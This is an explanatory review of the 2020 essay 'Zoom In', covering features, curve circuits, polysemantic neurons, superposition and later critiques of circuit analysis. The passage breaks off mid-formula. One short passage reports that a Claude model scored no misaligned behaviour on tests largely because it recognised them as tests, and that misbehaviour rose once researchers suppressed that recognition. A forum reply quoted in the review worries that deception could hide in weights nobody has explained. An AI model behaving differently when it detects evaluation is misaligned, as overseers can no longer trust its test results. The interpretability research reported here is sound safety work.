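# "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020): its three claims about neural networks and what became of them

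## The essay, its comparison with cell biology, and the field that grew from it

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* is an essay about how to study the inside of an artificial neural network. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all of OpenAI, published it in the online journal Distill on 10 March 2020. It makes three claims. The first is that a trained network consists of features, each of which responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which a researcher can read as small algorithms. The third, which the essay calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks.

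The essay became a founding text of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network by identifying the algorithms its parts carry out. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later introduction to the field, starts from the essay's three claims.

### Neurons, weights and features

A neural network does a great deal of simple arithmetic. Its units, the neurons, stand in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies every one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In the networks that concern the essay this function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output, its activation, is therefore

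aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and bⱼ is a constant that shifts the threshold. A positive weight means that neuron i excites neuron j, a negative one that it inhibits it. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them, example after example, until the network makes fewer mistakes. What comes out is a list of millions of numbers, all of them open to inspection and none with a label.

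Image networks mostly use convolution, so each neuron computes an activation at every position of the image, using the same weights each time. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, say five by five, with one weight for each relative position. This matters for the essay because a person can view the grid as a picture.

Most of the essay's examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It was trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories, about a hundred of them kinds of dog. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough, according to the project's page on Distill, for a group of people to go through them one by one. The essay defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, but the authors usually discuss the simplest case, a single neuron.

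To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can collect the photographs that activate it most, but these can mislead. In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a neuron whose top photographs show dogs' heads. It may detect heads, but it could equally detect snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Feature visualization helps to decide between these readings. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels in ways calculated to raise the neuron's activation, so everything that appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation. For this neuron, the final image combined snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly like a head, which is evidence against the other two readings.

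### The microscope and Schwann's cells

The essay takes its title from the history of science. Olah and colleagues argue that at certain moments a new instrument let scientists "zoom in", and a new science grew up around what they saw. The microscope led to cell biology, and X-ray crystallography, by showing the structure of DNA, led to molecular biology. These instruments added precision, but more importantly they changed what scientists studied. Cell biology is a different subject from zoology, rather than a more careful version of it. Most interpretability research in 2020 sought a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed instead to spend thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights, and to see what kind of science developed.

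"Zoom In" modeled the form of its three claims on the work of Theodor Schwann, the German physiologist who published an early version of cell theory in 1839. The essay reproduces a textbook summary that attributes three claims to Schwann: that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things; that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms; and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the essay calls the third "horribly wrong".

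The model is an odd one, and the authors chose it because it was fallible. They see value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it may prove false, so they call their own claims "speculative". They also intend the claims partly as advice about useful ways to think of networks, which is easier to defend than a law of nature.

The essay's history of cell theory is right in outline, but Olah and colleagues admit that they could not trace the source of the textbook summary, and Schwann sorted the ideas differently. According to *The Kantian account of mechanical explanation of natural ends*, a study of biology in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Schwann used the name "cell theory" for the statement that all parts of plants and animals share one principle of development, the cell. He put the idea that every cell has a life of its own in a speculative closing part, which he did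 not count as cell theory. So the error about how cells develop was close to what Schwann thought well established, and some of his speculation has lasted.

Schwann wrongly supposed that cells form when a formless substance, the cytoblastema, clots into a nucleolus (the small body inside a cell's nucleus), which then gathers material around it. *Once upon a time the cell membranes* compares this process to the growth of a mineral crystal. Schwann took the account from the botanist Matthias Schleiden, who had watched the endosperm of palm seeds, a nutritive tissue in which several free nuclei appear before any walls divide them into cells. Schleiden concluded that all cells arise around a free-floating nucleolus. His observation was sound, but *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy* points out that this kind of division occurs only in the endosperm. In 1852 Robert Remak rejected free cell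 formation outright, as *Virchow's Pathological Views* recounts, and the pathologist Rudolf Virchow then popularized the rule that every cell comes from another cell.

A bold claim that turns out false also does harm, which the essay doesn't mention. According to *A Glance at the Rise and Progress of Cell Theories*, an old medical article, the mistaken idea that cells develop without any pre-existing cell persisted for years because of Schleiden and Schwann's authority. A New York histologist was still teaching it in 1857.

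The essay closes with a second lesson from the microscope, which is that interpretability researchers need not despair if colleagues find their work unscientific. It says microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings with the first picture of a cell, and that this qualitative result changed the world. Nineteenth-century physicians were less positive about the early microscope. In *The Cellular Theory*, an 1868 lecture, Stein held that imperfect instruments had kept early microscopy from producing much of value to medicine, and he credited Schleiden and Schwann with laying the theory's foundation. Hooke's book appeared in 1665, so on Stein's account that foundation came about 170 years after the first picture of a cell. The comparison therefore supports patience more than it supports expecting results soon.

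### Interpretability as a natural science

An analogy was not enough, because in 2020 researchers did not agree on what a good result in interpretability looked like. "Zoom In" describes this situation using Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which distinguishes normal science, in which a community shares a paradigm, from periods in which it lacks one and researchers struggle to be productive. Interpretability seemed to the authors to be in this pre-paradigmatic stage, without a consensus on its objects, methods or standards.

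Researchers from deep learning tended to want a common benchmark for interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction preferred user studies. Olah and colleagues instead proposed a standard from natural science, because they thought researchers too often judged whether a method was useful and too rarely whether it led to true statements. They suggested treating a network something like an organism in biology, by making empirical claims about it and trying to falsify them.

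Claims about a few neurons are much easier to test than claims about a whole network, which are hard to formulate and seldom robustly true. Somebody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, and can then change them to check the prediction. Olah's slides include such a test, in which the network misclassified animals facing right after its detector for right-facing heads and necks was removed. If a circuit is small enough, claims about it can be checked by mathematical reasoning.

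Studying small circuits limits scope, as the essay openly acknowledges. A true statement about six neurons is far from a statement about what the network will do. The authors expect that "with sufficient effort" people could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits, and much depends on that expectation. The 2020 slides show that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80 per cent in the early layers, and Olah wrote that no human yet understood any non-trivial network.

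Some philosophers of science have since agreed with the essay about method. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that the usual divide-and-conquer explanations do not show how a trained system works as a whole. They recommend that AI researchers borrow discovery strategies from the life sciences.

### From a Slack channel to a field

Olah had presented the argument before the essay appeared. The programme of IEEE VIS (2019), a visualization conference in Vancouver, lists his keynote on 21 October 2019, "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks", and the abstract already mentions the microscope and crystallography.

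The essay opened the Circuits thread, an experiment in publishing on Distill. The thread collected short articles, each on one circuit or a small family of features, and invited critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Anybody could join the Slack channel and suggest an article. Earlier contributors decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor stepped in if they disagreed. By the time of Olah's slides, the channel had more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about ten, from several institutions, were researching circuits. The thread ran to nine articles. Its core group stayed small even though anybody could join, and Distill's citation for the thread lists nine contributors, six of whom also wrote the opening essay.

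The essay also reached people who worried about dangerous AI. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, recommended it on the AI Alignment Forum in a post also titled *Zoom In*, mainly because specific, testable claims give other researchers something to build on. In Hubinger's view, once researchers have established that networks contain meaningful circuits, finding another one counts as science.

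The replies were more guarded. One reader feared that researchers would become very good at explaining 95 per cent of the weights while what mattered, such as deception, lay in the other 5 per cent. Another suggested testing for this by rebuilding the network from the understood part alone and measuring how much performance dropped. A large drop would mean that the explanation was incomplete even as science. A third saw evidence against the claims in residual networks, very deep networks in which each layer adds a correction to a running signal, because they looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a sequence of steps a person could follow. A more basic question was why anyone should expect a large computation to be understandable, when many are not. The best answer in the thread was that trained networks are a special case. They learn from the real world, which is full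 of repeating structures such as trees and cars, and a network that predicts it well will probably reflect some of them. This gives some reason to hope for understandable features, but it does little to address the worry about the last 5 per cent.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah coined the field's name, "mechanistic interpretability", and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread. The closest phrase in the essay is "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", in a note on who did what. Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Saliency methods dominated interpretability at the time, and several papers had cast doubt on them.

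Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, the AI company that Olah co-founded, and switched to studying the networks behind language models. In December 2021 they began a successor series about these networks, the Transformer Circuits thread. An early success was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", it finds an earlier "A" and uses the letter that followed it to help the model predict "B".

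### Who was first?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the standard account of these years. He describes Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding how neural networks work internally, and acknowledges that his own experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view.

The essay is more modest about its originality. Its authors say that others had already made similar claims about features and universality. They cite 2014 work on object detectors in networks that classify scenes, a 2017 paper on a neuron that tracks sentiment in product reviews, and a 2015 study of whether different networks learn the same representations. Several of their tests of single neurons are classic methods from visual neuroscience. They also cite sceptics, including researchers who had found that image networks rely heavily on texture.

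Saphra and Wiegreffe dispute the founding story on other grounds. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. They had studied individual neurons, often with causal interventions, and had debated correlation and causation well before the circuits researchers arrived. The older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing its work. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see their effect. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the same clash.

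This complaint seems fair about what happened after 2021, but weaker about the essay. The essay was about computer vision, and Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves call the approach "crucial and novel within computer vision". Their larger point is that "mechanistic interpretability" can now mean a search for causal mechanisms, any look at a model's internals, the work of a particular community, or interpretability in general. People who want the old sense have begun to say "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, as *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* notes for newcomers.

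### Is a true statement about a network enough?

By the essay's standard, any true finding counts, however small. The main objection is that a field can accumulate such findings without getting closer to what it needs. This objection carries most weight when it comes from people who have tried the approach, and in December 2025 it came from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

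Its main example is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large list of candidate features. The team spent much of 2024 on them, judging them by how accurately and how sparsely they reproduced the activations, but later found that it could not say what a better score meant. It learned more from practical tests. The team had predicted that a classifier built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly did not. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

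Anthropic had a simpler success with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0 per cent for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Researchers did not need a full account of the model to find a direction in its activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

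*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes the question "Aren't you just giving up?" and answers yes with respect to complete reverse-engineering. A footnote explains that networks seem to have some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance, and that almost all progress has been on the legible part. If so, the examples in "Zoom In" may be sound and still not add up to an understanding of the network.

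The two standards overlap, since the team accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. They differ over who or what picks the questions. One commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that a ten-year horizon would have ruled them out. Another took the opposite side, citing Kuhn's claim that paradigms win by solving problems that practitioners recognise as acute. On this view, proxy tasks may be how interpretability finally acquires a paradigm.

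Leo Gao defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing values here and there. A proper debugger immediately shows how many of one's assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that understanding should carry over better to future systems, while a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. As a sign of progress, Gao points out that the best-known circuit in a language model in 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for one simple behaviour. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models it trains from scratch to have few connections.

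A critic replied that full understanding is impossible in principle, because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. The critic added that being certain of even one answer about the model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Gao accepts that the goal may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

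## Features and circuits: the examples that could be read from the weights

The essay's claims about features and circuits depend on each other. Researchers can learn little from a weight between two neurons until they know what the neurons respond to, and some of the best evidence about what a neuron responds to comes from its weights. "Zoom In" therefore uses one example, the curve detector, for both claims. Curve detectors fall between edge detectors, which most researchers in 2020 accepted that image networks contain, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubted.

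### Directions and subgraphs

Olah and colleagues define a feature, in the essay's glossary, as a function that turns an input into a single number. A direction in a layer is such a function because it takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If a layer has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 5, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the activation 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, and the direction (1, 0, 0) is the first neuron. A feature is meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property that a person can put into words. It may still be noisy, so a few odd activations do not refute the claim that it is meaningful.

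A circuit is a subgraph of the network, in which an edge joins two features in adjacent layers. Between single neurons, the strength of the edge is the weight that training produced. Between two directions it is

n₁Wn₂ᵀ

where W is the table of all weights from the earlier layer to the later one, and n₁ and n₂ are the lists of coefficients that define the two directions. The formula multiplies every weight in W by the coefficients of the two neurons it joins, and adds up the results. In a convolutional network the result is a grid, like the weights.

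The essay's pictures of weights are approximations. Many of its neurons belong to branches of InceptionV1 in which one convolution reduces the previous layer to fewer channels and a second, 3×3 or 5×5, computes the neuron from those channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the two convolutions together and show the product as one set of weights, which, they acknowledge, ignores a ReLU in between. The product is exact only while the intermediate units are above zero. When one falls below zero, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the influence that the product assigns to the path through it disappears.

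### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels in its preferred orientation, and responds more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them. "Zoom In" summarises the case that they detect curves in seven arguments, four about behaviour and three about weights.

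Feature visualization provides the causal evidence. For these neurons it always produces curves, even when the program also rewards variety, which counts against the idea that they respond to something that merely accompanies curves. But the method shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron could respond weakly to something different.

Photographs from the dataset cover the rest of the range, though they can mislead about causes. For example, many of the photographs that most excite one of the ten, 3b:379, show clocks. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve, an imperfect one, a curve facing another way, or none. Strong activations matched the labels well, but the neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly and often for images in which Cammarata had seen no curve.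 When the authors weighted each case by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noise, citing pictures of what had driven the neuron, which revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Those pictures are a kind of feature visualization, so they are not an independent check, and 45 per cent is a large share to attribute to error and noise.

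For more control, the authors drew curves with every orientation and many radii. The best of these drawings raised a neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated the neurons less than smooth arcs did, but the activation rose as the authors rounded the angles off. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Another is that drawings can exclude only the alternatives that somebody thought to draw.

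The remaining behavioural argument, joint tuning, concerns the ten neurons as a group. Rotating a photograph that excited one neuron gradually reduced that neuron's response and increased the response of the neuron for the next orientation. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of one thing. Their coverage has gaps, which neurons that respond to two orientations help to fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find, in these gaps, further curve features that are not apparent from individual neurons. This fits the essay's definition of a feature as a direction.

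A later result fits it less well. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026, with Cammarata as a co-author) grouped directions into blocks and found that the curve neurons all read from one "curve manifold", a smooth shape in the space of activations. On this account, the network represents curve orientation as a continuous quantity, and the ten neurons sample it at ten points. The neurons still detect curves, but a single direction is too small a unit to describe what the layer represents. If features are blocks, the connection between two of them is a small table of numbers instead of one number.

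### The sceptics and the trouble with visualizations

Olah's slides list four of the works that doubted such findings. The result about texture came from Geirhos and colleagues (2018). Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks use patterns too subtle for people to see. Morcos and colleagues (2018) questioned whether neurons with an obvious meaning matter much to a network's performance, and Donnelly and Roegiest (2017) re-examined a supposed sentiment neuron. The drawn curves are strong evidence against the texture objection, since a plain line on a plain background has hardly any texture. The evidence is weaker for dog heads. Olah and colleagues observe that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates strongly with an object. Olah also concedes in his slides that some networks, such as those trained to play Atari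 games, seem largely not to learn meaningful features.

Later work challenged feature visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built a six-unit circuit into InceptionV1, the network the essay had studied. One unit distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 per cent accuracy and switched the circuit's output between two sources. The output unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a doughnut. With this method, the team could rearrange the visualizations of the whole last layer or replace them with the Mona Lisa, while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In ResNet-50, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

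Nobody had tampered with the network in the essay, so these demonstrations prove only that the method can fail. Geirhos and colleagues' check on ordinary networks is more worrying. If a visualization of a cat unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs of cats, then the visualization should activate much the same units across the network as those photographs do. They found that visualizations mostly activate different ones. They also proved that the method can't be guaranteed to be reliable for a network without knowing something else about that network.

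This weakens the case for the curve detectors only somewhat, because six other arguments support it. It matters more for the thousands of neurons that nobody spent months studying. "Zoom In" treats a visualization and dataset examples together as a strong argument for these neurons, and that argument now depends more on the dataset examples.

### How the weights make a curve

Curve detectors in mixed3b take most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each early curve detector connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The early detector therefore excites the later one when it detects a piece of curve at any point along that shape. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at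 those points, so they inhibit the later detector. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

The following grid is an illustration with invented numbers. It connects an early detector for arches to a later one:

```
 0   2   3   2   0
 2   0  -1   0   2
 0  -1  -1  -1   0
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose the later neuron has a constant of −4. An arch in the right place makes the early detector output 1 at the five positive positions, so the sum is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 7, and the neuron fires. A straight line along the top row might raise the early detector only to 0.3 at each position in that row. The weights there total 7, so the sum is 0.3 × 7 − 4 = −1.9, which ReLU turns into zero. An upside-down arch activates a different early detector, whose grid has the opposite signs, so the sum is −11 − 4 = −15. Similarly, the images that give the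 real neuron its most negative sums before the ReLU contain curves in a clearly different orientation.

Reading the weights can reveal a second cause of firing that none of the photographs showed. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, but they add that there are "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of". In the illustration, forty more inputs with a weight of 0.05 each, all active at 1, would add 2 to the sum and make the neuron fire for the straight line. Small weights can therefore be ignored only if they rarely act together, and examining the large weights cannot show whether the small ones do.

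Another argument comes from the next layer, where the neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and use the detectors as one would expect. This makes it unlikely that the network uses the detectors mainly for something else, though a signal that merely correlated with curves could work nearly as well for the same neurons.

### The hand-written copy

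The last of the seven arguments became central to *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues. The article traces the curve-detection algorithm back to the input. Simple edge filters combine into short lines, which combine into longer lines and early curves, which in turn combine into the curve detectors. The whole circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Olah then wrote a small program that used the same principles to fill in the weights of a blank network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. At first he avoided looking at the original weights. The artificial neurons respond to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations.

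A working copy shows that the stated algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the original neurons might also do something else, so the authors also put the copy into the network. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reports the results in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). Setting the curve neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and substituting the hand-written version recovered half of the lost accuracy.

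Christiano thought this was the most exciting part of the Circuits thread, because replacing a piece of a network without harming it would be much stronger evidence than anything else available at the time. He also gave reasons for caution. The sample was small enough that the result could be noise. Setting neurons to zero may do unusual harm, so even a crude imitation might recover half the loss. Curve detectors may also be among the easiest circuits to copy. Because the hand-written version worked in greyscale, Christiano expected more effort to give better results, and he recommended "finishing the job" on curves as a project for newcomers.

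### Blurred backgrounds and dog heads

Researchers might expect to find curve detectors, which raises the suspicion that they find what they look for. High-low frequency detectors, which puzzled the researchers at first, help to answer that suspicion. These neurons, also in the early layers, respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other contains only smooth, gradual variation. They probably help to find the edges of objects, since photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background. Like curve detectors, they form a family with different orientations, and all seven arguments apply to them with some adjustment.

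The essay's most elaborate circuit recognises dogs' heads across four layers. Three of those layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each stage, which sharpens the contrast between them. Their outputs combine in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Position matters throughout the circuit. The units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side, and the final neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads in regions that extend in different directions, so that the snouts line up at the same point.

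The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, though it could have managed with a simpler response to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. This counts against the view that such networks detect only texture. Olah's test of removing the right-facing detector shows that the pathway affects the network's answers. But according to a note in the essay, information about the parts of a head also reaches the later detectors by more direct routes that bypass both pathways. The essay doesn't measure how much those routes contribute.

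The essay calls recurring patterns like these "circuit motifs", a term from systems biology. In equivariance, the same circuit appears several times in rotated or mirrored form, so someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine. In "unioning over cases", the network detects variants separately and then combines them, as with the dog heads. In a third motif, superposition, the network spreads a feature over many neurons. Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, since each motif simplifies every network in which it occurs. However, biologists find motifs in graphs with few connections, and Olah leaves open in his slides what the equivalent would be in a network where nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

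*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a curve circuit in a vision transformer. Much as in InceptionV1, colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and curves and lines into a detector for more complex curves. An early objection was that residual networks have no distinct steps to read, and it applies equally to vision transformers, which share their design. The circuit shows that a network can make gradual adjustments and still have readable steps, at least in early vision. However, its features had to be learned with a second model, whereas those in the essay were mostly the network's own neurons.

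### From weights to traced graphs

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) notes that even in InceptionV1, neurons with several meanings made it harder to read circuits directly from neurons in the later layers. This is harder still in language models. According to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the idea that each neuron corresponds to a feature is mostly true of InceptionV1 and at best slightly true of transformers, the networks behind language models.

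Anthropic's answer in 2025 was circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues described in *Circuit Tracing* and Lindsey and colleagues applied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers train a substitute for part of the model, built from learned features instead of neurons. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer, and keep the largest contributions as a graph. In one test, the prompt is a question about the capital of the state that contains a certain city, and the graph shows an intermediate step for the state. The interpretability company Goodfire has since tried the method on a known mechanism in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Other researchers have returned to plain neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that small sets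 of neurons carried the intermediate steps in the same city task, and that changing their activations changed the answer.

These graphs are circuits in a looser sense. The essay's definition requires the weights "in the original network", and the curve circuit's weights are the same for every image. A traced graph describes one prompt and is computed using a substitute for the original network. Nanda calls "circuit" a fuzzy and poorly defined term, and separates end-to-end circuits, which lead from a model's input to its output, from cases like the curve circuit, which ends at a neuron. Hanna, in a proposal for a Google PhD fellowship, objects that many circuits in language models are only lists of the components that perform a task, which show where the work happens but don't explain what each component represents. Hanna proposes circuits made of features instead, which is close to the essay's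 original proposal.

### One behaviour, several circuits

The essay's aim of explaining behaviour through circuits is harder to achieve if several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. They also started from proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network, and found several that matched its internal computation perfectly.

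The problem appears in real language models as well as in small networks on toy tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. The study also compared two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting their activations to zero and replacing them with activations from other inputs, and found that they gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. This supports Christiano's worry about the curve experiment, which relied on zeroing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and concluded that circuit-level evidence was not robust to them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to submit such evidence to a regulator.

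Circuits that look different may carry out the same computation, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests. Biology has many cases of different structures performing one function. *Explanation Multiplicity* measured whether its circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not. Different circuits may still share a computation for some behaviours, but researchers have to test this each time.

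This problem affects the curve detectors less than most later examples. The weights leading into neuron 3b:379 are part of the network, so researchers don't have to choose them. They start making choices when they leave out the small weights, or ask which parts of a network suffice for a behaviour. Training a model to have few connections, as Gao's group at OpenAI does, should leave less to choose from. But *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated the group's main results and then gave four lines of evidence that the pruning method yields circuits that misrepresent how the model works. Its author warns against simply seeking the smallest circuit that performs well, since a small circuit can do the task differently from the full model.

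## Neurons with several meanings: the cat and car examples and their re-reading

The curve detectors could be understood partly because each has one meaning. Olah and colleagues admitted that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and they called these neurons polysemantic. Their example was 4e:55, a neuron in one of InceptionV1's later layers that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They concluded that these had nothing in common, because feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

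It isn't necessarily a problem for a neuron to respond to different things. The neuron for dogs' heads responds to heads facing either way, and the essay's glossary term "multifaceted" covers both this neuron and 4e:55. But unlike with 4e:55, a person can see why the two kinds of head belong together. So whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on what the observer notices, and much of the dispute that began in 2026 is about this.

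Polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later car-detecting neuron might exist because car fronts are good evidence for a car, but it also makes cats' legs count as evidence for a car, and another weight has to cancel that effect. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could unfold a network into one with pure features, or train networks that never form polysemantic neurons.

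### The car among the dogs

"Zoom In" uses a circuit to explain neurons with several meanings. In layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than forming a better car detector as might be expected.

The network first had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed cars with dogs. To Olah and colleagues, this order suggested that mixing had some advantage, because a network that had mixed them from the start might simply have failed to separate them. They called the phenomenon superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, since cars take up none of their own. A later layer can still recover the relevant information as long as cars and dogs don't occur together.

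A small example shows how this could work. Take a layer of two neurons that has to store three features, and for simplicity let activations be negative as well as positive. Each feature gets a direction, and the three directions point 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features by multiplying each direction by the strength of its feature and adding the results, so the layer's activations are h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. A later neuron reads feature j by using the coordinates of vⱼ as its weights. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and an interference of −0.5 with each of the others. The table shows the later neurons' sums before and after ReLU.

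| Strengths stored (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sums before ReLU | Strengths read |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two features at full strength reduce each other to half, and three cancel out completely. If one of two features is weaker, it can disappear. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

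Larger layers can hold more features with less interference. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically interfere by about 1/√512, or 0.04. ReLU removes only the negative half of this interference, but a slightly negative constant in the reading neuron removes the positive half. If dozens of features are active at once, the small errors add up and the method fails again.

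In the example, both neurons are polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that some neurons must be polysemantic when a layer holds more features than it has neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons could store just two features, along the diagonals (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), and each neuron would still respond to both. A neuron with several meanings is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The car circuit was supposed to be better evidence, because it seemed to show the network putting features into superposition.

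### Toy models and sparse autoencoders

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic's researchers showed that superposition can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, sometimes in regular shapes such as the triangle above. When features were often active, the networks stored only the most important ones.

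If real networks do the same, researchers have to find the directions before they can read anything. Sparse autoencoders were the main tool for this. The autoencoder takes a layer's activations h and computes a long list of numbers fᵢ, most of them zero, each with its own direction dᵢ. Training adjusts everything to make

‖h − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

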